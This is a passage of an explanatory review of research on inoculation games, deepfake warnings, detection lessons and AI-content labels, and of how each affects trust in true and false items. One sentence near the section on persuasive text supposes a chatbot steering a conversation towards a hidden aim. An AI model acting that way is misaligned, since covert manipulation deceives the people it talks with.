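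Some of this was better judgement, because AUC rose by 0.39 standard deviations in Harmony Square with feedback. The gains in three Bad News experiments were much smaller, at 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19, and one of the 0.06 gains was not significant. The researchers could not randomly assign players inside a public game, so those with and without feedback took part in different months and may have differed in other ways.

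None of the six experiments tested feedback without a game. Leder and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback exercise alone might improve people's judgement, though they doubt that many would volunteer for it. If it does, then the game, which is the part most like a public warning, mainly adds suspicion.

### The inoculation researchers' reply

Leder and colleagues call the fear that inoculation could have devastating consequences "hyperbolic". They argue that a humorous game is unlikely to make anyone stop believing verifiable facts, and that people still find a headline highly reliable if its rating falls from 6.5 to 6 out of 7. They also note that Hoes and colleagues found no general fall in trust in the media, and that belief in fake news is associated with lower regional vaccine uptake in the United Kingdom, while belief in real news shows no clear link with it. They see the effect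 on true news as a flaw in some designs that developers can fix, since a short exercise can reverse it. They want researchers to judge a game partly by whether people enjoy it and whether it can reach a large audience.

The argument that a half-point fall in a true headline's rating hardly matters is fair for headlines that people already know to be true. It is less convincing for uncertain ones, such as the tweets in the Canadian replications. Participants first rated most of those tweets in the middle of the scale, where a half-point fall can turn a neutral rating into mild disbelief. The same argument would also mean that the games' successes hardly matter, since Bad News alone lowered ratings of misinformation by 0.37 points.

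In the more substantial reply, Simchon and colleagues analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and response bias did not increase. Stafford reports in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter post about the dispute, that the ROC curve for inoculated participants in their main graph lies above the control group's along its whole length. Inoculated participants therefore did better whatever their general level of suspicion.

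Simchon and colleagues' analysis directly contradicts Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's 2023 reanalysis and draws on far more experiments. It also covers videos, which the reanalysis left out. Videos might improve judgement even if Bad News does not, but that difference cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Simchon and colleagues also report an improvement for games.

Other large trials also suggest that inoculation need not make people more suspicious. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports three randomised trials, with 2,326 people, of Bad Vaxx, a game about vaccine misinformation. Players became better at distinguishing vaccine misinformation from other content. Playing a character who fights misinformation worked better than playing one who spreads it, as players do in Bad News. *Psychological inoculation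 strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested a message about judging the accuracy of claims. The message made people slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations, and made no meaningful difference to their judgements of true statements on either side.

### Why the studies disagree

Many of these experiments test belief in true news with only two or three headlines. In the experiment by Leder and colleagues, playing Bad News without feedback lowered belief in true news, but participants rated only two true items. Most of the fall came from a *Psychology Today* post about exercise keeping the brain in good shape. Belief in the other item, a *Guardian* headline about Apple, Google and Amazon being the world's biggest brands, did not fall significantly. With a different pair of true items, the researchers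 might have found no added suspicion, or more of it. Adding participants doesn't solve this problem, because they all rate the same few items.

The proportion of false items may matter too. According to Graham and colleagues, an earlier study found that Bad News raised ratings of true items when half the items were true, but not when most were false. People may notice that most items are false and adjust their ratings. Most ordinary news is true, so neither mix resembles it.

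Another difficulty is that participants often see one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards. If the second set is easier, everyone seems to improve. This was a suspected weakness of a 2023 study by Iyengar, Gupta and Priya, in which all participants saw the two sets in the same order. The 1,002 participants, recruited through Indian universities, became much better at discriminating after playing Bad News (by 0.45 standard deviations).

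In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them to control for order effects. Average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Suspicion did not change significantly either, so the game appeared to do neither good nor harm.

However, counterbalancing does not fully explain the different results. If the second set of headlines was simply easier, the 74 participants who saw the headlines in the original order should have improved, but they did not. Seabrooke and colleagues recruited people through an online research panel instead of colleges, and the headlines were older by then, so either difference might be responsible. Their sample was large enough to detect an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations reliably, but could easily have missed one of 0.1.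 The study also had no control group, and it kept the original's two true and six false headlines per set.

Stafford's main reservation about the analysis of 33 experiments is that the same extended research group ran them all. If that group's false items share some unrealistic feature that makes them easy to recognise after training, all the experiments will overstate the benefit, and more experiments with such items won't correct the error. He therefore gives the 33 less than 33 times the weight of one contrary study, although the new analysis did make him more confident that inoculation works. The critics are also a small group, and Higham co-wrote both the 2023 reanalysis and the Indian replication. This makes the Canadian teams' results more valuable, even though those teams reused the original experiment's design and many of its tweets.

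Pfänder and Altay, who found that people already lean towards doubting news, are working on an analysis that could help settle the matter. They are collecting participants' individual answers from studies of many kinds of misinformation intervention, calculating changes in d' and c for each experiment, and pooling the results. They registered their plan in December 2024 and have described the work in slides titled *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, but do not appear to have published final results.

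### Manipulative style and false content

Another reason Bad News might fail to improve judgement is that it teaches people to notice techniques that accurate reports also use. Seabrooke and colleagues cite a study that found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers, and note that the game gives players little help recognising true news.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, measured how often such techniques occur in 214,646 claims examined by fact-checkers. About 65% of the claims appealed to emotion, and about the same share to authority. These figures don't cover accurate news. If a fifth of accurate items also appeal to emotion, someone who reads 95 accurate items and 5 false ones, and distrusts every emotional appeal, would reject about 19 of the accurate items and 3 of the false ones.

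To avoid this, Guo, Ye and colleagues wrote a briefing that describes the common techniques and reminds readers that a persuasive technique does not by itself make a claim false. They first tested it on language models, which rated claims about events after their training. When one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given only the description of the techniques, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 out of 7, but its ratings of false claims did not fall. With the reminder included, its ratings of true claims rose and its ratings of false claims fell.

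They then gave 749 American adults either this full briefing, one of three partial or alternative briefings, or none. Each person rated 7 true claims and 13 AI-written false ones. The full briefing widened the gap between true and false ratings by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not significant. AUC, which was not the study's main measure, rose from 0.76 to 0.80, and this was only just significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims that participants had described as unfamiliar, but hardly changed on familiar ones. A briefing may therefore help most with new claims that fact-checkers haven't reached. But people who had learned the techniques named one in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% among people without a briefing.

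Unlike the Canadian students who played Bad News, these participants did not become more suspicious of true claims, even when the briefing left out the reminder. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 out of 7 in all five groups. The test could rule out only changes larger than 0.3 standard deviations, not falls as small as those Hoes and colleagues found in the United States, but there is no sign of such a fall in the averages.

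## Telling people that deepfakes exist

A reader can judge a headline partly by whether its claim makes sense. A deepfake may show a politician saying something plausible, so the viewer also has to judge whether the recording is authentic. A warning that deepfakes exist doesn't explain how to do that. Such warnings are common. For *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) searched five of the most popular American news sites in March 2021 for articles mentioning deepfakes. Of the 11,700 they found, 62.5% used words such as "threat", "danger" or "warn".

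### Two experiments with a bare warning

Ternovski and colleagues tested a warning that deepfakes exist on Americans in two online experiments in 2020. Half the participants saw a video under the heading "WARNING" and the sentence "Computer scientists are increasingly concerned about 'DeepFake' videos". The text explained that a computer could now convincingly alter videos of people so that they "appear to say things they've never said". It did not claim that the video below was a deepfake or describe any signs of one.

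In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a fictional politician, who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording, and the other half saw a deepfake of it with the same words. The researchers made the deepfake by training a model on other footage of the actor and laying the face it generated over his own.

The second experiment used only a real video, from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. That is an unusual position for a Republican, and all 1,925 participants knew he was one, so they had some reason to find the clip suspicious. The researchers did not make a deepfake of him, for ethical reasons.

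Near the end of each survey, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that a computer had faked the video. The table groups their answers for two of the videos.

| | Disagreed that it was fake | Neither | Agreed that it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the actor, no warning | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Deepfake of the actor, warning | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Real video of Romney, no warning | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
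| Real video of Romney, warning | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

With the warning, 11 more people in every 100 recognised the deepfake, but 10 more in every 100 also rejected a real recording of a politician. The warning also raised average suspicion of the real video of the actor more than of the deepfake version, by 0.73 points compared with 0.50, though this difference was not significant.

The actor's deepfake and Romney's speech are different videos, so their percentages don't give a proper d'. But on the z scale used to calculate d', the warning moved the two shares by almost the same distance (0.32 and 0.30 standard deviations). The warning would produce this pattern if it made people readier to call any video fake but no better at telling fakes from real ones. If someone watched 95 real clips and 5 deepfakes, changes of this size would mean recognising about 0.6 more deepfakes and rejecting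 about 10 more real clips.

The warning also made people 14.1 percentage points less likely to answer "true" when the survey asked whether Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, although they had watched him say so minutes earlier. A politician who wants to disown a real recording could exploit this kind of doubt, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

These experiments are good evidence that a bare warning creates suspicion. They are weaker evidence that a warning can't help people detect deepfakes, because they used only one deepfake, which was very hard to detect. It had the same words and nearly the same face as the original, and participants who weren't warned could not tell the two apart. The warning contained no information that could have helped people do so.

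The position of the warning also matters, because it appeared directly above the video, where a viewer might reasonably take it for a comment on that video, much like a label. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that people usually hear about deepfakes in the news, perhaps long before they see a suspicious clip. The effect may fade in the meantime, or repeated news coverage may strengthen it, but their experiments didn't measure either possibility.

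### "At least one of which is a deepfake"

People might do better if they know for certain that they will see a deepfake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 1,093 people in the UK five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. For two of the three groups, the fourth video was a well-made deepfake.

Without a warning, people whose set of five videos included the deepfake were no more likely to report something out of the ordinary (32.9%) than people who saw five real videos (34.1%). In both groups, the video people most often found odd was a real one.

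The remaining 365 people read that they would see five videos, "at least one of which is a deepfake video", and then picked out the ones they thought were fake. Only 21.6% chose the deepfake alone. About a third chose a single real video, and 45% chose two or more videos, including at least one real one.

The instruction made these false alarms more likely. It ruled out the answer "none of them", so people who couldn't tell had to pick something, and four of the five videos were real. "At least one" also suggests that there may be several, so someone anxious not to miss a deepfake had good reason to pick two or three videos. But picking the deepfake and one real video scored no better than missing the deepfake entirely.

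The 21.6% therefore understates people's ability. Lewis and colleagues calculate that someone who judges each video correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only 11.6% of the time. Among participants who picked just one video, 39.3% picked the deepfake, almost twice the 20% expected from guessing. If the instruction had said "exactly one", the overall success rate might have been closer to 39.3%.

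Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning made people more sceptical of all the videos. They may be right, but no group was asked to pick out fakes without the warning, so the 45% has no baseline.

Their data on people who had already heard of deepfakes are more informative. Among participants who saw only real videos and no warning, those who already knew about deepfakes were 14 percentage points more likely to report something odd. People who knew about deepfakes were not significantly more likely to report something odd when the set included the deepfake than when it didn't. Prior knowledge was thus associated with more suspicion but no clear gain in detection. However, this knowledge was not randomly assigned, so those who had it may have been warier for other reasons, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate gain in detection.

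### How many fakes people see

People are much better at telling deepfakes from real videos when the speaker's face and voice are familiar. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, ran five experiments, mostly with speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In one, viewers correctly identified 86% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes with computer-generated voices. These rates give a d' of about 1.7, whereas discrimination between the two videos of the unknown actor was near zero.

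If deepfakes become more common, people might learn to spot them or might stop believing anything. To test this, Groh and colleagues showed 1,006 people 20 speeches each, as transcripts, audio or video. For some people 4 of the 20 were fabricated, and for others 16 were. Participants did not learn the proportion or which of their answers were right until the end.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the balance of errors did. People who saw 16 fakes were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones. They were more inclined to believe what they saw, even though most of it was false, perhaps because people expect about half the items in such a test to be fake and answer accordingly. The two groups seem to have been about equally able to tell real speeches from fake ones, but they differed in response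 bias. Seeing many fakes without feedback doesn't automatically make people more suspicious or better at spotting them.

The share of fakes still determines how much a suspicion is worth. Lewis and colleagues set out the calculation using Bayes' rule. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of videos that are fake, then the chance that a video someone calls fake really is fake equals

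hπ / [hπ + f(1 − π)]

Viewers of the presidential videos flagged 72% of the fakes and 14% of the real videos as fake. At those rates, a viewer who calls a video fake is right 84% of the time if half of all videos are fake, but only 21% of the time if 5% are. When fakes are that rare, even a fairly skilled viewer who acts on every suspicion will reject more real videos than fake ones.

Another of these experiments came closer to ordinary viewing, because the 200 participants did not know it was about fakes. They read, heard or watched ten items and wrote down what came to mind. Half of them first saw a blatant deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses change shape on screen, and this apparently had much the same effect as a bare warning. Those people voiced suspicion about real items 6.3 percentage points more often than the others did, a large increase given that participants overall suspected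 only about 5% to 9% of real items, depending on the format. Their suspicion of fabricated items was 7.4 points higher, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

### Teaching people what to look for

A lesson, unlike a bare warning, can teach people the signs that distinguish a fake. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons about AI-generated images with no lesson. They recruited 1,200 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,112.

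- **Text.** Five written hints described common errors, such as extra fingers, glossy skin, objects that could not work, impossible shadows and culturally implausible scenes.
- **Pictures.** Each of the same hints came with a fake image that illustrated it.
- **Game.** Players saw the same hints and images and had 30 seconds to click on each error for points.
- **Practice.** People judged five real and five fake images and learned after each one whether they were right. They received no hints.
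- **Explanation.** A paragraph described how image generators work.

Everyone then judged 5 real images and 10 fakes. Geissler and colleagues later preregistered their hypotheses and repeated the experiment with 600 new participants. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from the original experiment and the second from the repeat. The values of d' and c are approximate because they are calculated from group averages.

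| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real images believed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61%, 68% | 84%, 83% | 1.28, 1.45 | 0.35, 0.24 |
| Text | 69%, 80% | 83%, 78% | 1.44, 1.59 | 0.23, −0.04 |
| Pictures | 74%, 81% | 80%, 83% | 1.49, 1.84 | 0.09, 0.04 |
| Game | 66%, 78% | 81%, 75% | 1.30, 1.43 | 0.24, −0.05 |
| Practice | 60%, 69% | 84%, 85% | 1.26, 1.54 | 0.38, 0.27 |
| Explanation | 64%, 72% | 84%, 80% | 1.37, 1.43 | 0.31, 0.14 |

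The lesson with pictures worked best, raising recognition of fakes by 13 percentage points in both experiments. It also raised d', which measures how well people tell fake images from real ones, and made people more suspicious. The text lesson improved this ability less.

In the repeat, people who played the game recognised 9 percentage points more of the fakes than people without a lesson, a significant gain. But they also believed 8.5 points fewer of the real images, so the game made them more suspicious without improving their ability to tell real from fake (d').

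Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons can improve detection "while maintaining trust in real images", but their tests don't quite establish this. They tested whether they could rule out an effect of 5 points or more, in either direction, on accuracy for real images, and the result was "undecided" for every lesson in the original experiment. The lesson with pictures may have lowered accuracy on real images by as much as 9 points, or not at all. The repeat experiment is more reassuring, because people given that lesson believed almost exactly as many real images as people given no lesson, but each group had fewer than 100 people.

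For someone who sees mostly real images, whether the lesson is worth having depends on how many more real images it would make them reject. Among 95 real images and 5 fakes, the lesson with pictures would help a person catch about 0.65 more fakes. It would also make them reject nearly 4 more real images based on the original experiment, but only 0.2 more based on the repeat.

Two weeks later, participants judged a new set of images. In the original experiment, people who had taken the lesson with pictures still recognised 5 points more fakes than those who had taken no lesson, but the difference was no longer significant. In the repeat, the difference was 8.6 points and significant. Some benefit may last, but a single short lesson probably needs refreshing.

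### Other tests of detection tips

Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, gave American participants a warning, tips for spotting deepfakes, or both, as text, an infographic or a video. The tips improved detection and made people feel more capable of it. A week later, confidence had slipped in some groups, but accuracy was still high in all of them, so the follow-up provides little evidence that tips have a lasting advantage over a warning.

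Their result and an experiment at the University of Iowa both fit the idea that people need to know what to look for. In the Iowa experiment, which one of the researchers describes in The Conversation, messages explaining the threat and characteristics of deepfakes helped people recognise political ones. But neither finding settles what happens to trust in real videos.

Even specific teaching can reduce trust in real images. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025), tips about AI-generated images helped people distinguish true headlines from false ones. According to Geissler and colleagues, those tips also made people worse at recognising real images. They suggest their own results may have differed because participants in the headline study judged news stories with pictures and could draw on their existing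 beliefs about the stories.

Written tips had almost no effect on accuracy in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes* (Somoray and Miller, 2023). The 454 participants, mostly Australians recruited through social media, judged 20 ten-second videos of unknown people. Half first read ten tips from the MIT Media Lab, such as checking whether the skin on the cheeks and forehead looks too smooth or too wrinkly. This group judged 61% of the videos correctly, compared with 60% for the rest. Both groups had a d' of only about 0.5, on a measure of how well people tell real videos from fake ones where 0 is chance.

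Earlier researchers had rated these deepfakes difficult or very difficult to detect, so the flaws described in the tips may have been hard to see. Somoray and Miller note that people commented on the recruitment posts with their own tips, and some of the control group may have read them. Reading about smooth skin may also help less than seeing an example of it, since pictures worked better than text in the image experiments.

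The tips did not make people more suspicious either, but this experiment could hardly have detected such an effect. Before starting, participants learned that exactly half the videos were deepfakes and had to answer a question about this correctly. Anyone who kept to that proportion would call about ten videos fake, however worried the tips had made them. Participants judged 51% of the videos to be real.

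### How long visual cues will last

Teaching people to spot visible errors works only while fakes contain them. The example images in the lesson with pictures showed errors such as merged hands and a floating saucer, and came mostly from DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator released in 2023. Newer generators make fewer of these errors.

Recent tests suggest that untrained viewers now have trouble telling synthetic video from real video. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected clips of single people speaking in public, some real and some made by seven modern video generators. People recognised 52.6% of the synthetic clips and 76.0% of the real ones, which gives a d' of about 0.8. The best automatic detectors did little better than chance on these clips, so viewers can't just rely on software instead.

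How well people detect a fake video depends heavily on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips. They recognised 79% of the clips in which AI had animated a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from a written description. They also called 36% of the real clips fake, so d' for the text-generated clips was only about 0.2, close to guessing. The clips' subjects differ too much from the presidential speeches to show a trend over time, but a lesson about visible flaws would have few examples to draw on in the text-generated clips.

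An outdated hint may also do harm if real images often fit it. Looking for extra fingers is fairly safe, since few people in real photographs have them. But the lessons that Geissler and colleagues tested also taught people that fakes often look "a bit too perfect", like a photo in a magazine, and may show scenes unlikely to occur in the real world. Real magazine photos also look like that, and much real news is unlikely. As generators improve, such hints will catch fewer fakes but cause as many false alarms as before, so the lesson will gradually turn into a general warning.

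One alternative is to train people's overall impression of a face instead of teaching them to look for errors. According to the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, its researchers drew people's attention to six qualities, including symmetry, memorability and expressiveness. Every participant improved, and the best became nearly perfect. The test used faces from StyleGAN, an older type of generator, and the researchers do not yet know whether the skill carries over to other generators.

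People can also use what they know about the speaker and the situation. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) lists several strategies, including asking whether the speaker is likely to have said this and checking the claim elsewhere. Checking elsewhere doesn't depend on flaws in the video, so better generators won't make it obsolete. Asking whether the statement is in character is riskier because real statements can be out of character, as Romney's defence of abortion rights was for a Republican.

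### When real items keep their credibility

Real videos clearly lost credibility when people learned that deepfakes exist but not how to spot them. Both the bare warning about deepfakes and the blatant deepfake that some participants in the study by Groh and colleagues saw first had this effect. Specific cues do better because they give viewers a reason to accept an image as well as a reason to reject it. Someone who has looked for merged hands and impossible shadows and found none has some grounds for believing the picture.

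The image game and the lesson with pictures used the same hints and the same fakes, but in the repeat only the game clearly reduced belief in real images, so hints alone don't explain the effect. Players searched for errors in pictures that always contained one. Similarly, some people read that "at least one" of five videos was a deepfake. In both tasks, it was never correct to conclude that the whole set was free of problems, and people may have come to expect problems in real items too.

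Lessons about deepfakes may need to include real examples. Geissler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which repeated training on synthetic faces made people call more faces fake, which its researchers blamed on the lack of real faces in the training. In Geissler and colleagues' own experiments, only the practice exercise included real images, and people who did it believed slightly more real images than any other group did, both times. The differences were too small to be significant, and ten rounds of practice did not help people catch fakes. But the differences fit the results for Bad News, where exercises that included real headlines raised belief in true news.

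A test made up mostly of fakes can also hide a loss of trust in real videos. Groh and colleagues mention an experiment with 94 people in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. The test had 25 deepfakes and 4 real videos, so a person who had learned only to call every video fake would have scored 86%.

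## Labels on individual AI-made items

A general warning doesn't identify which items are suspect, so it can cast doubt on all of them. A label is attached to one item, such as the words "AI-generated" under a photograph. In principle, it can lower trust in that photograph without affecting trust in others. The "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags that Clayton and colleagues tested came close to this, lowering belief in false headlines without measurably changing belief in true ones.

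### Labels about origin and labels about harm

Those tags marked claims as doubtful or false. Many AI labels say only how an item was made. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) call these process-based labels and contrast them with harm-based labels, which warn that an item may mislead. Neither kind can replace the other, because an AI-generated picture can illustrate a true story and a genuine photograph can mislead.

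Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels that say an image was made with AI and labels that warn it is misleading on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a "False" label by 0.23 and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. The "False" and "Manipulated" labels also reduced people's willingness to share or like the post, but the "AI-Generated" label had no significant effect on either. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

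Because every post was misleading, these experiments can't show whether the labels improved judgement or only added suspicion. They do show that people take process labels, which describe only the content's origin, as a guide to whether it is true. On average, participants reported that every label, including these, helped them at least somewhat to tell whether the content was true.

The European Union requires a process label. Under Article 50 of its Artificial Intelligence Act, deployers (broadly, the organisations and professionals who use an AI system) must disclose that a deepfake "has been artificially generated or manipulated", but they don't have to say whether it misleads. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, gives August 2026 as the date set for the labelling rules to take effect, and €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue as the maximum fine. Since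 September 2025, China has required labels on all AI-generated text, audio, images and video, with penalties for labelling human work as AI-generated.

### Deepfakes that still persuade

People have good reason to disregard a deepfake of an event that never happened. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether they do. They made a deepfake in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. Before watching, some participants read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

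The first experiment had 175 participants. One group saw the labelled deepfake, and the other saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Participants then rated the official's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The average rating was 0.87 after the labelled deepfake and −0.40 after the inaudible confession.

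A second experiment, with 275 people, added unlabelled videos and a real recording of an actor reading the same script. A third, with 223 people, used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The table shows how many participants judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| | No label | Labelled as a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real video | 89.7% | 65.8% |
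| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real video | 83.3% | 78.9% |

Only 10.4% of those who couldn't hear the official's confession judged him guilty on the basis of the video, so the label left much of the deepfake's influence in place. In the second experiment, the average guilt rating was −0.29 with the inaudible confession, 2.14 after the unlabelled deepfake and 0.62 after the labelled one, which means the label removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect on guilt ratings.

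Clark and Lewandowsky put more emphasis on participants who agreed that the video was fake. Across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of them still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. But this group appears to include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked if the video was a deepfake, and someone who is unsure can reasonably give a confession some weight. The official and the influencer were also fictional, so participants may have treated the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, although nobody's written answers suggested it.

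Wrongly labelling the official's real confession a deepfake lowered the share of people who judged him guilty by 24 percentage points, while correctly labelling the deepfake lowered it by 39 points. For the influencer, the wrong label lowered the share by 4 points and the correct one by 32. People seem to have checked the label against what they saw. Most of those who called a labelled deepfake fake mentioned flaws in the video, and fewer than half mentioned the label. Each group had only 34 to 60 people, so the differences are imprecise. A general warning that deepfakes exist lowered guilt ratings after both the real and the fake confession, but didn't make people more likely to call either video fake.

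A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found the same partial effect in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then saw a video of an AI-generated witness accusing a local politician. Some also saw a label warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely to be false. They rated the politician less guilty than people who saw the video without a label, but much guiltier than people who saw no video. Even when a voiceover also told participants that the witness had fraud convictions, the video kept about half its effect.

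Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep believing an accusation when they have no other explanation of what happened. The case file listed no other suspect, so anyone who dismissed the witness was left with an unsolved crime. If so, a label would work better alongside an account of what really happened, but the researchers didn't test this. The problem may also extend to candidates for office. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage that deepfakes did to politicians.

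Building a label into the picture can make it more convincing. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023), in *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, used software that exaggerates the flaws in a deepfake until the face ripples and warps. Without the distortion, people recognised 73% of deepfakes when half the videos were fake and 55% when a fifth were. With it, they recognised about 95% in both cases. They also accepted the software's classification more often when they saw the distortion than when they read a sentence calling the video fake. However, the software distorted every fake and no real video in these tests, so the results apply only to a detector that makes no mistakes. The researchers also did not measure whether recognising a fake stopped it from influencing people.

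### Persuasive text

A process label gives people less reason to reject an argument than to reject a video, because an argument for a policy can be sound whoever wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each saw a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The message came with a label naming an expert AI model as the author, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label.

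The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label changed persuasion by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). If the label reduced persuasion, it probably removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Participants who saw the label also rated the message as no less accurate and were no less willing to share it.

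Gallegos and colleagues treat this result as a limit on what labels can achieve, which it is if a government hopes that labels will weaken AI propaganda. But it isn't evidence of poor judgement, because the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, and people who judged the arguments on their merits had no reason to change their minds on learning who wrote them. The label also called the AI an expert, which may have offset any distrust. By contrast, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one, especially when the supposed human author was an expert.

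These messages hid nothing that the label could have revealed. By contrast, if a chatbot steers a conversation towards a hidden aim, a notice that it is an AI doesn't reveal that aim.

### True headlines with an AI label

People trust news less when it carries an AI label, even when the news is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, participants saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. ChatGPT had written half of each kind from the full articles, and the rest were the original headlines written by humans. Some participants saw no labels, some saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on various headlines, and some saw the false headlines labelled as false.

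An AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.66 percentage points, and the effect was about the same for true and false headlines. Labelling false headlines as false lowered these ratings by 9.33 points. Human headlines wrongly labelled as AI-made lost about as much credibility as those ChatGPT had written. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as more accurate than the human ones by 0.23 points on a six-point scale. The AI label lowered accuracy ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points, roughly cancelling that advantage.

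The label affected true and false headlines about equally, so it seems to have made people more suspicious of the labelled headlines without helping them tell true from false. It could hardly have helped, because the AI headlines in the experiment were no more often false than the human ones. A label saying how an item was made can calibrate trust only as far as the item's origin predicts whether it is true. If AI-made items were more often false than others, the same loss of trust would be partly justified.

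The loss of trust did stay with the labelled headlines. Participants' general trust in news and journalists didn't change.

In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi found that the lower ratings came from what people assumed the label meant. The label had no significant effect when participants were told that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished its style, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings only when participants were given no explanation, or were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article.

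AI labels also reduce belief in content other than headlines. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports this effect for a news article, using a random sample of British adults instead of volunteers from an online panel. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended, but also lowered belief in the accompanying posts when their claims were true.

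### The cost of disclosing AI use

People can also lose trust in the person or organisation behind an item. Schilke and Reimann tested this in 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) reports that, in their experiments, disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not participants already suspected it. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports that both individuals and organisations were trusted less because participants saw their conduct as less legitimate. It also reports that the loss was smaller among people who viewed AI favourably or thought it accurate.

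These results are a problem for any system that relies on people to label their own work. Disclosure puts honest users of AI at a disadvantage, which those who stay silent avoid unless somebody finds them out. Dibia cites an analysis of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction on Amazon, where none of the books with substantial amounts of apparently AI-written text disclosed it. Article 50 requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, but a fraudster who clones a voice is unlikely to comply. Labels may therefore be missing from the items where they are most needed.

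### What people infer from a missing label

Missing labels matter more if people take them as a sign that an item is genuine. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues reported that labelling some false headlines as false raised belief in false headlines without labels. They called this the implied truth effect. A reader who sees that somebody is checking headlines may assume that an unlabelled one has passed. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

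Some of this inference is sound. Suppose that a share π of all items are fake, and that labels catch a share r of the fakes and never mark a real item. The chance that an unlabelled item is fake is then

π(1 − r) / (1 − πr)

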